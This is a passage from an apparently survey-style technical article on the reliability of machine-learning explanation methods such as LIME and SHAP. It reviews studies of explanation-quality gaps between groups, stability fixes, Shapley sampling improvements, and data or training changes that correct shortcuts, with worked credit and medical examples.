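| Overlap between its training and test data falls from 100% to 20% | 0.18 → 4.46 | 0.08 → 2.2 |
| Difference between groups in how a feature relates to the outcome rises from moderate to high | 3.70 → 27.63 | below 0.6 throughout |
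| Effect of a variable omitted from the model rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.27 → 1.55 | 0.03 → 0.06 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is that making one group scarce did not widen the gap. Both groups followed the same rule, so the model could learn it from either. When the network's inputs included group membership, which had no direct effect on the outcome, the gap was larger and shrank to 1.1 points as the groups became equal in size. However, this equal-size setting appears to be the same as the full-overlap setting in the second row, where the gap was 0.18, so differences of about a point may be noise.

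To reduce the overlap between the two groups' data, Mhasawade and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group's training cases with low values of one feature. The network's gap then reached 4.46 points when group membership was an input, but only 0.84 when it wasn't. A plausible reason is that a model without this input applies what it learned about low values from the other group to the disadvantaged group.

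By far the largest gap arose when the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. In the advantaged group, one more unit of the main feature raised the score behind the outcome by 0.5. In the disadvantaged group, it lowered the score by 0.5 in the moderate setting and by 1.5 in the high one. The gap was 27.63 points when the network was not given the group, compared with 5.92 when it was. Without that information, the network could still partly infer the group from the other features, whose usual combinations differed between groups. It probably learned a rule that bends between one group's typical values and the other's, which LIME's straight line could not match.

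Logistic regression can't learn such a bend, so LIME can copy the model easily. The model's accuracy became less equal between the groups as the difference grew, but its explanations remained almost equally faithful. A small fidelity gap therefore doesn't show that the model works equally well for both groups.

The results for the Adult dataset only partly agree with the simulations. Mhasawade and colleagues treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately (76 to 79 percent, against 90 to 92 percent for women). Neural networks again had larger gaps than logistic regression. But raising men's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent reduced one logistic regression's gap from 3.77 to 1.40 points, whereas sample size had hardly mattered for logistic regression in the simulation. Leaving out nationality, which the researchers assume affects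 income directly, narrowed the neural network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points instead of widening it. With more overlap in working hours, the network's gap fell in one version and rose in the other, depending on whether gender was one of its inputs.

The abstract describes the Adult findings on omitted variables and differing relationships as consistent with the simulations, which seems too strong. The researchers could not vary the strength of either factor in real data, so the Adult findings don't test whether the gap grows as either factor gets stronger.

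### Newer tests on text and images

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to text, applying six attribution methods to five language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters. Of 5,040 combinations of model, method, dataset, quality measure and random seed, 72 percent showed a significant difference between male and female texts. In 55 percent, the difference also reached the usual threshold for a small effect.

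The researchers also trained two of the models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", and differences between genders remained in more than 80 percent of runs. They conclude that biased data cannot be the only cause and that the explanation methods contribute. But the task here was to classify the sentence's gender, so every difference between genders was also a difference between the model's two output classes. A model may well recognise the two classes in different ways, like the classifier described earlier that identified one class by the absence of a name. Different explanation methods also often favoured the same gender for a given model, which suggests that the direction of the gap depends more on the model than on the method.

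Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, shows how much a gap between groups can depend on the cases in each group. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer. Jaheen trained three types of network to recognise malignant lesions and checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell on or near the lesion. One of the heatmap methods was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. Its brightest point fell on or near the lesion in 44 percent of the images of dense breasts and 58 percent of the images of non-dense breasts.

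However, heatmaps locate calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) less well than solid lumps, and calcifications made up 59 percent of the lesions in dense breasts, compared with 32 percent in the other breasts. After adjustment for the type and size of the lesion and other features of the image, the difference fell from 14 to about 8 hits per 100 cancers, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On the study's main measure, which compares the brightness of the lesion with that of the rest of the breast, a significant gap remained for one of three heatmap methods. This gap came mostly from one type of network and was no longer significant when the adjustment could differ between methods.

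The adjustment may remove too much, since density could itself affect which lesions radiologists find. The networks also relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so a heatmap that highlighted other areas may sometimes have been correct. Balagopalan et al. and Dai et al. made no comparable adjustment, and some of the gaps they found might also shrink if the groups had similar cases.

Explanations can also become less reliable for some groups when language models put attributions into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations for people with unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs or education. The texts were less accurate for some groups because those groups more often had feature values that led the models to write plausible but false statements. Using a more faithful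 language model removed this difference in accuracy. When the prompt disclosed a person's sex, race or other protected attribute, some groups also got less explanation or a more negative tone. Withholding the attribute mostly prevented these differences in length and tone, but did not correct the false statements.

### Do the proposed fixes work?

Balancing the groups is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Balagopalan and colleagues duplicated cases from smaller groups before fitting decision trees as surrogates. This did not narrow the gap between groups on most datasets, and it widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive-care data. In a dataset like Adult, where the larger group has the worse explanations, duplication gives more weight to the group that already has the better ones. Gaps also remained when the researchers balanced the data for the original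 model.

Robust training of the surrogate did somewhat better. The method, Just Train Twice, fits LIME's linear model once, finds the points it gets wrong, and fits it again with extra weight on those points, without using group labels. For neural networks, it narrowed the gap on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, where the gap was only 0.7 points in AUROC to begin with. The improvement was statistically significant only for Adult, and only at the 10 percent level, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

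The 2021 paper by Dai and colleagues instead adds a fairness penalty to the error and complexity terms that LIME already minimizes:

$$\lambda\,\bigl|DP(f) - DP(g)\bigr|$$

$DP$ is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, computed for both the model $f$ and the surrogate $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The surrogate should show as much inequality as the model does. In a test with one neural network on COMPAS, the penalty reduced the mismatch, but the method minimizes that same quantity. The paper calls its proposal "a provocation to start the conversation".

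The penalty also doesn't ensure equal fidelity, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses 40 percent of each group. If the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 15 percent of group B, always by approving people the classifier refuses, its refusal rate for the group is 25 percent and the penalty registers the error. If half of the disagreements go each way, the refusal rate stays at 40 percent and the penalty registers nothing, although 15 percent of the group still get a wrong explanation.

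Other remedies change the model. Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks to make more equal predictions, and the trees' accuracy gap on the bar exam data fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but an AUROC gap of 7.0 points remained. Pushing the predictions closer to full equality produced a network that predicted a pass for over 99 percent of students, which a surrogate can easily copy. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) proposes training the model to reduce the gap in explanation quality as well, by making the groups' internal representations more alike both with and without the most important features.

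Some recent work aims instead to give similar people similar reasons. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two applicants who differ only in their group. Both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces such differences in attributions, and finds that training for equal outcomes alone doesn't reduce them. The penalty may make the model fairer, but it doesn't make its explanations more accurate. If a model treats debt differently in the two groups, a faithful explanation has to show the difference.

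## Which changes to the explanation method make it more stable, and at what cost?

A change to the explanation method makes explanations more stable only if it addresses the cause of the variation. Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of features with a correlation of 0.9 and found that retraining reversed the order of two features in the same group 18.7 percent of the time. Recomputing SHAP on bootstrap samples, which reduces estimation noise for a single model, left the rate at 18.8 percent. Averaging SHAP over 25 models cut it to 3.7 percent. More sampling is the right choice when the variation comes from the explainer's own randomness.

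### Testing whether LIME has drawn enough points

S-LIME keeps drawing points until each of LIME's choices of feature is unlikely to change in a rerun:

1. It draws an initial set of points, such as 1,000, and starts the lasso.
2. Before adding a feature, it compares the two candidates most correlated with the unexplained part of the output.
3. If the gap between them is large enough, it adds the leading one and moves to the next feature.
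4. If not, it calculates how many points would make the gap large enough, draws them and starts again.

The gap is large enough if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two correlations, $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of their difference with $n$ points, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5 percent. The factor of 2 is there because the rerun would be as noisy as the present run.

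In the earlier example, $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.70x_3$, the gap between the second and third features is about 0.88 standard errors with 1,000 points. The test requires a gap of 1.645 × √2, or 2.33, standard errors. The gap measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of points, so S-LIME would need about seven times as many. If two features are equally important, no number of points is enough, so the user has to set a cap. When S-LIME reaches the cap, it makes a last pass without testing, so the explanation may be less reliable than the user expects.

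Zhou and colleagues set the cap at 10,000 points for 50 breast cancer patients. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.90 to 0.98 for the top feature, but only from 0.80 to 0.84 for the top five. For the sepsis network, which has 600 inputs, the index for the top five rose from 0.34 to 0.99, but this took up to 100,000 points per explanation, compared with 1,000 for ordinary LIME. The researchers did not run ordinary LIME with as many points, so much of the gain may come from the extra points alone rather than from the test, which determines when to stop adding them.

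S-LIME does not correct for testing several features in sequence. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, tightened the test to fix this and reran it 50 times for each of 30 cases on five datasets. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit in every setting where the test gave a result, but on two of the datasets the test could not confirm the top five features.

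Adding more points also doesn't change where they come from, which had a much larger effect than random variation in Burger's experiment. S-LIME can therefore give a stable explanation that describes the model's behaviour too far from the applicant.

### Giving each attribution a margin of error

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which return a credible interval for each attribution, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Both methods treat the classifier's output at each sampled point as a linear function of the features plus a random error, which may be larger for points further from the input. Each interval is centred on the attribution that ordinary LIME or SHAP would return from the same points.

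The width of the interval tells the user whether a ranking is worth reading. If the intervals for income and savings overlap widely, their order is uncertain. The user can also estimate how many more points a narrower interval would take:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here $S$ is the number of points drawn so far, $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of the points. $W$ is the desired distance from the attribution to either end of the interval, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 100 points, $s^2$ = 0.04 and $\bar\pi$ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.05 requires about 390 more points, and one of ±0.025 requires about 1,870 more. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 points depending on the image and the precision. Using the same number for every image would therefore waste queries on some and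 leave the explanations of others too noisy.

Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 points and checked whether they contained the attributions computed from 10,000 points. On COMPAS and German Credit, the 95 percent intervals did so 95.5 and 96.9 percent of the time for BayesLIME, but 87.9 and 89.6 percent for BayesSHAP, so the SHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow. The 10,000-point attributions came from the same method as the intervals, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the explanation matches the classifier. BayesLIME reports the error of the linear fit separately, and that error doesn't shrink to zero with more points if the classifier's response is curved.

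The paper also reports that the Bayesian versions were 53 percent more stable on average when the input shifted slightly, though BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German Credit. The intervals don't change the attributions, so the likely cause is a second technique, focused sampling, which queries the classifier mainly at points where the linear model's prediction is most uncertain. In a test on photographs of bulldogs, focused sampling settled within a couple of hundred queries, while random sampling took over 1,000. The study measured stability with the Lipschitz ratio, which also rises with the explainer's own noise, so the gain may be partly or wholly a reduction in that noise.

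### Removing the randomness altogether

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's random points with real training records. The method divides the training data into clusters, picks the cluster containing the record nearest to the case, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on that cluster. No step is random. On three medical datasets, ten runs of DLIME for one patient always selected the same features, while LIME's selections differed by an average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 9 to 58 percent.

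DLIME's perfect score follows from its design. Fixing LIME's random seed would produce the same score without making the explanation any more accurate, and Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity. They used only two clusters for all three datasets, so a patient's "neighbourhood" could be half of the training data. The hepatitis data had 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, so each cluster had an average of 32 records to fit a model with up to 20 features. A patient near the border between clusters could also get a very different explanation after a tiny change in one measurement.

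Using real records is still reasonable, as Burger's more accurate local explanations suggest. But the method then needs access to the training data and enough records near each case, and there may be too few near an unusual applicant.

### Better sampling for SHAP

SHAP's sampling noise comes from sampling both subsets of features and background rows. Better methods for choosing subsets reduce only the noise from the subsets. Kernel SHAP, the standard version for arbitrary models, estimates all the attributions at once by fitting a linear regression to the model's outputs for the sampled subsets. Most implementations also use paired sampling, which evaluates each subset along with its complement (all the other features).

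Paired sampling has long worked well in practice, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves why. Any function $v$ of subsets is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $T$ contains every feature outside $S$ except $i$, then an even function has $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(T)$ and $v(S) = v(T \cup \{i\})$. Adding $i$ to $S$ therefore changes the output by the opposite of adding $i$ to $T$. The two changes have equal weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel. Paired sampling keeps the even part from adding noise to the regression.

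Other improvements change which subsets are drawn. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often than medium-sized ones. With 20 features, it draws subsets of size 1 about five times as often as subsets of size 10. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, show that drawing every size equally often guarantees accuracy, measured by how well the regression fits, while the number of model evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their method, Leverage SHAP, had on average about half the error of the SHAP library's optimized version of Kernel SHAP.

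A third approach fits a flexible model to the sampled outputs and computes that model's Shapley values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) corrects the result by sampling what the fitted model missed, so the noise depends only on the size of that remainder. Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, fits only odd terms. They compared the methods at about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows average squared errors, which are comparable only within a column:

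| Method | DistilBERT text model, 14 features | Breast cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding features in random orders | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight datasets, though it did not have the lowest error on every one. On the breast cancer data, its error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's. With plain random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so reducing it that much would require eight times as many samples.

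None of this helps if the background rows are the problem. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and therefore only 1,024 subsets, so SHAP can evaluate all of them. The remaining variation comes from the background, and going from 100 rows to the 1,600 mentioned earlier raises the cost from about 100,000 model runs per applicant to 1.6 million. (K-means summaries are cheaper but change the attributions, as described earlier.)

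Goldwasser and Hooker also devised tests of how far down a SHAP ranking is reliable. For a neural network trained on German Credit, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of applicants at the 5 percent level. Their method StableSHAP then draws new samples only for pairs of features whose order is unclear. If two attributions differ by 0.02 and single samples of each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the pair needs about 540 samples per feature at an error rate of 10 percent. In every test that finished within the sampling limit, the error rate stayed at or below the chosen level, and the total number of samples was similar to the SHAP package's defaults.

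### Smoothing and certified stability

Smoothing makes an explanation less sensitive to small shifts in the input by averaging over nearby inputs, but it loses local detail. For the earlier function, whose output is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) is (1, 0), while SmoothGrad gives about (0.53, 0.47). If $x_1$ rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01, as the gradient predicts, but SmoothGrad predicts about half that increase. SmoothGrad does better for the earlier rise of 0.5 in $x_2$, where it predicts about half the true increase and the gradient predicts no change. Smoothing also requires many gradient calculations per explanation, and with too few, the average varies between runs.

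Some recent methods certify that an explanation is stable, but the certificate may not guarantee what a user expects. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction when the rest are masked. They call it stable if revealing a few more features doesn't change the predicted class. In one of their examples, LIME's explanation of a photograph was enough for the classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more pieces of the image changed the prediction to coral reef.

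Suppose the refused applicant's explanation consists of the debt ratio and loan duration, and masked features take their average values. The score is −1.0 + 0.60 + 0.48 = 0.08, so the bank still refuses her. Revealing her income or savings raises the score, but revealing her years in the current job lowers it to −0.12, and the bank approves the loan. If we add at most one feature, three of the four possibilities, including adding none, preserve the refusal, so the stability rate is 75 percent. If the explanation also includes income, the bank refuses her whichever other features are revealed.

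Jin and colleagues estimate this rate by random sampling. To be within 5 percentage points of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

samples, however many features there are. If 59 random additions in a row leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of all possible additions would change it. For an explanation with 15 features left out, there are 121 ways to add up to two of them, so as many as six could still reverse the decision.

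An earlier method could rule out every such reversal, but only for a smoothed version of the original classifier that averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. Stronger smoothing gives stronger guarantees but lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing improved stability with little loss of accuracy.

These certificates apply to the prediction and do not show that the attributions would stay the same if the applicant's income changed by £10. The bounds described earlier for SHAP and SmoothGrad do limit how much the attributions can change, but they require a limit on how fast the model's output can change, which is often impractical to compute for a large network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists certificates for attributions as an open research direction.

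### Averaging over many models

To reduce training randomness, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages each feature's importance over independently trained models. Suppose the debt ratio is more important than loan duration by 0.02 on average, and the gap varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the normal approximation, a single model reverses the order with probability Φ(−0.02/0.05), or 34 percent. Averaging over $M$ models divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. To bring the probability down to 5 percent, the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so

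$$M \ge 1.645^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = 2.71 \times \frac{0.05^2}{0.02^2} \approx 17$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation.

| Models averaged | Wrong order, gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.005 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 46% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% | 41% | 50% |
| 17 | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 24% | 50% |

With a gap of 0.005, the bank would need 271 models. In practice the bank doesn't know the gap. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating it from five models, but in this example that estimate has a standard error of 0.022, which is larger than the gap. The bank could estimate a gap of 0.04 and conclude that it needs 5 models, or estimate 0.01 and conclude that it needs 68.

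The last column shows why interchangeable features must be reported as tied. Averaging over more models brings their importances closer together, but either feature is still equally likely to come out slightly ahead. Averaging alone doesn't produce a tie, because with 25 models, one of the two features must rank higher in at least 13. The bank therefore needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair of features as unstable if the average gap between their importances is below 1.96 standard errors.

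This rule is stricter than the sample-size formula. With 17 models and a true gap of 0.02, the average shows the right order 95 percent of the time, but the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors only 38 percent of the time. The bank would usually report a tie between features that differ. It would need about 49 models to establish the order 80 percent of the time.

Caraker and colleagues also built a longer version of DASH that trains 200 boosted models with random settings, discards the inaccurate ones, and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. On the breast cancer data, the rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.925, compared with 0.376 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. Retraining with different seeds and averaging reached about 0.86, and in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 the two methods were almost equally stable. The longer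 version also limits each tree to between 10 and 50 percent of the features, which spreads credit among similar features, perhaps more evenly than the bank's own model does.

Training the models takes the most computation. One way to reduce it is to start with five models and train more, up to 25, only if some pairs remain unclear. This should take about 12 models on average, but it is a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. A single faulty model can distort the mean. Using the median guards against this, but it takes about 57 percent more models for the same precision, or 27 instead of 17.

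### When the average describes no model

The main objection to averaging is that the averaged explanation may not be true of any model. For example, if one model uses only the first measure of debt and another uses only the second, the average splits the credit equally between the two measures, which is wrong for both models.

This matters to an engineer or a refused applicant, who asks about one particular model, but much less to a researcher who asks about the world. Caraker and colleagues accept the objection. For debugging, they recommend reporting the deployed model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

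A lender can avoid the conflict by basing decisions on the average score of all 17 models. Shapley values are additive, so if the models are explained with the same background rows, the average of their signed SHAP values is exactly the SHAP explanation of the average score. The lender then has to run and maintain 17 models instead of one.

### Reporting a range of importance

An average can also hide disagreement between models. If a feature adds 0.4 to the score in half of the models and subtracts 0.4 in the other half, its average signed attribution is zero, as if no model used it. Reporting the range over the Rashomon set avoids this. In the debt example with a correlation of 0.99, the attribution to $x_1$ ranges from about 0 to 2 across all linear models whose squared error is within 0.005 of the best, but the total attribution to both measures stays within about 0.14 of 2. These ranges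 show that debt matters and that the data don't determine which measure matters more.

The range can still mislead if an important variable is missing from the data. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) give an example from FICO's credit data in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When the share of accounts with a balance was the only feature in the analysis, its importance was clearly above zero. After they added other features, the interval for its importance included zero, while the interval for an external risk score did not.

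Their method, UNIVERSE, widens the range to allow for variables that nobody recorded. Suppose the bank doesn't know which borrowers are self-employed. The best possible model would use this information, and fixing it at "yes" or "no" gives two simpler models that use only the recorded features. The analyst supplies an upper limit on the loss that either of these would have on all borrowers. Both must then belong to the set of models with a loss below that limit, so the lowest and highest importance in the set give bounds for the true importance. The method also raises the limit to allow for sampling error, by

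$$\varepsilon_n = (\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest possible losses, $C$ is an upper bound on the number of models in the set, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, and $n$ is the number of rows. With losses between 0 and 1, a million models and $\delta$ = 0.05, this adds 0.09 to the limit with 1,000 rows and 0.03 with 10,000.

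The guarantee depends on the limit the analyst sets, which cannot be confirmed from the recorded data. If the limit is too low, the range may miss the true importance, and if it is too high, the set includes so many poor models that nearly every feature's range will include zero. The method also assumes that the simpler models belong to the class being searched. Finding every near-best model is practical only for some classes, such as small decision trees.

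### Errors in the data remain

Averaging over seeds removes only the variation that the seeds cause. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.05 in the example combines 0.04 from the seed and 0.03 from the sample of borrowers. If the bank trains every model on the same records, averaging shrinks the 0.04 but not the 0.03. With unlimited models, the chance of the wrong order falls only from 34 to 25 percent, even though repeated averages on those records would agree almost perfectly.

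Systematic errors are worse because averaging models, like adding rows, makes the wrong order look more certain. If recording errors reversed the gap of 0.02, so that loan duration led by 0.02, a single model would have a 34 percent chance of showing the true order, and an average of 17 models only a 5 percent chance.

The other remedies don't correct for wrong labels either. Using more LIME points or SHAP samples describes the trained model more precisely, including anything it learned from wrong labels. UNIVERSE allows for missing variables, but it still selects models by how well they predict the recorded outcomes, so wrong labels can exclude the models that would have shown each variable's true importance.

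## Which changes to the data or the training make explanations more reliable?

To correct what a model learned from wrong or biased data, a bank or hospital has to change the data or how it trains the model. In tests on X-rays, removing a shortcut from the training data improved both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Training a model to give a particular kind of explanation is riskier, because the explanation can improve while the model still uses the shortcut.

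### Correcting wrong labels

Random label errors shrink the gaps between features, and correcting the labels restores those gaps. In the earlier example with a quarter of the labels flipped, correcting half of the wrong labels would widen the gap between the debt ratio and loan duration from 0.05 to 0.075. The share of models that reverse the order of these two features would fall from about 15 percent to about 6 percent.

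To find the errors, the bank can train a model on part of the data, use it to flag other borrowers whose recorded outcomes have a very low predicted probability, and have staff check their files. The bank should not change the flagged labels automatically, because some of these borrowers will be genuine exceptions. Relabelling them would fit the data to the model's existing rule, which might make explanations more stable without making them more correct.

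In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with birds and dogs, correct labels raised accuracy by six points but left the attribution maps much the same. Correct labels could affect explanations more in a credit dataset with several features of similar importance.

### Collecting examples that break a shortcut

Suppose 100 training X-rays carry a hospital tag, and 98 of them show a disease. If half of the untagged patients are also ill, adding 96 tagged X-rays of healthy patients would make the tag useless as a predictor. The tag would still predict the disease if thousands of X-rays with the old pattern were added instead.

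Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, measured how a change to the training data affects both accuracy and explanations. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospital collections. In one version of the training data, 90 percent of the patients with the condition came from the first collection, so a network could use the collection as a shortcut. In the other version, half came from each. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

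They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. They scored the gradient maps by the overlap between the strongest pixels and a region that should contain the evidence. The overlap is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

Without the shortcut in the training data, AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for enlarged hearts and from 0.20 to 0.76 for pneumonia. The overlap between the marked pixels and the right region rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for enlarged hearts and from 0.10 to 0.17 for pneumonia, so roughly 29 percent of the pixels marked for pneumonia fell in the right region, up from 18 percent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain in AUC, because the shortcut versions were tested on images with the opposite correlation and the other versions on images with none.

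When no new images are available, a hospital can give some of the existing ones more weight in training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes one such method, Group DRO, which minimizes the loss in whichever group the model handles worst, such as healthy patients with a tag. It requires a record of which images have the shortcut. The method is designed to improve accuracy in that group, so better explanations would be a by-product.

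### Merging or dropping redundant features

If the bank replaces its two measures of debt with their average, retraining can no longer change how the attribution is split between them. In the earlier example, the borrower with a value of 2 on both measures gets an attribution of 2 for debt every time. This stability follows from the arithmetic, and merging the measures loses no accuracy here because the best model already used their average. With other data, the two measures may predict different things, so the bank would have to test how much accuracy it loses by merging them.

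Dropping one of two correlated features is riskier, because the correlation doesn't show which one is the shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, consider a case where a true cause and a shortcut are perfectly correlated. In that case, the lasso can give the shortcut all of the weight. An automatic search for redundant features could likewise remove the cloudy area in the lung and keep the hospital tag.

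A ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, can increase a shortcut's coefficient, although Hong and colleagues state that it never does. Suppose the outcome depends only on the true cause, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that cause. With unlimited data, ordinary regression gives coefficients of 1 for the cause and 0 for the shortcut, but ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gives about 0.73 and 0.23. A person with a value of 2 on both features would get an attribution of 0.45 for a shortcut that the unpenalized model ignores.

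### Tracing an explanation to the training examples behind it

If an explanation looks odd, the bank may want to know which past borrowers shaped it. Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, estimate this while the model is training:

1. Give the network random starting weights and put the training examples in a random order.
2. Update the weights using one example and recompute the explanation.
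3. Record the change in the explanation as that example's contribution, then move on to the next example.
4. Repeat this for $K$ passes through the data and $N$ new sets of starting weights, and average the contributions of each example.

The influence of example $i$ is therefore

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\bigl(V^{\text{after}}_{i,j,t} - V^{\text{before}}_{i,j,t}\bigr)$$

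where $V$ is a number that summarizes the explanation. In their experiments, $V$ is the average cost of recourse, meaning how much refused applicants would have to change to be accepted. If an update on one past borrower raises this average from 1.20 to 1.23, his contribution in that pass is +0.03. Finding a counterfactual for every refused applicant after every update would take too long, so the method uses the gap between the network's two output scores as a substitute.

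To test the method, Artelt and Hammer removed between 1 and 30 percent of the training examples, starting with those that raised the cost of recourse most, and retrained the network. They used the German Credit data and records of 442 diabetes patients, and computed actual counterfactuals by three different methods. The average cost fell in almost all cases, whereas it often rose when they removed random examples or the examples that mattered most for accuracy. Removing the examples that raised the cost most also made predictions worse, though less than removing those that mattered most for accuracy.

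In a second test, they tried to reduce the difference in the cost of recourse between men and women in the German Credit data. Removing the traced examples reduced it significantly. They used the split of the data with the largest difference, and such an extreme value would tend to shrink after retraining anyway, but removing random examples didn't reduce it significantly.

Recourse can become easier without the explanations becoming more accurate, because the counterfactuals may have been correct for the model both before and after the removal. If the removed borrowers had really defaulted, the bank would have a worse model whose requirements are easier for applicants to meet. The ranking is therefore most useful as a list of records to check for errors. Someone can also deliberately alter training data to distort explanations, which is another reason to check the records.

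*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a vision model's prediction to specific regions of specific training images. The method revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods had missed.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Instead of changing the data, one can penalize the model for relying on features that an expert has ruled out. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a loss that does this through the model's gradients:

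$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual log loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is forbidden for example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so this term penalizes only the slopes for forbidden features. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small.

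Suppose the bank forbids the use of loan duration because its staff recorded defaults on long loans too readily. A past borrower with the same details as the refused applicant defaulted. The model gives him a 64 percent chance of default, so the first term is 0.445. With two classes, the slope in the second term is $w(1-2p)$, where $w$ is the coefficient on duration and $p$ is the probability of default. Here the slope is 0.02 × (1 − 1.28), or −0.0056. Squaring it and multiplying by $\lambda_1$ = 1,000, the setting in most of the paper's experiments, gives a penalty of 0.032. If training halves the coefficient and adjusts the others to keep the probability the same, the penalty falls to 0.008.

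The example also shows a weakness of the formula. The factor $1-2p$ is zero when the probability is 50 percent, so a borrower at the bank's threshold adds no penalty, even though duration could easily decide his case. This matters little in a linear model, where one coefficient applies to everyone. But a neural network can have different slopes for different borrowers, so it could remain sensitive to duration near the threshold.

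Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty was 99.6 percent accurate on the training images and 55 percent accurate on the test images. When the penalty was applied to the squares, test accuracy matched the 96 percent that the same network reached on digits without squares.

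In a second test, they added four flower measurements to a small breast cancer dataset, with the flower species matched to the diagnosis. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92 to 81 percent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. The penalized network was almost equally accurate with and without them. This result is better evidence than a gradient map because it shows that the predictions no longer depended on the flower measurements.

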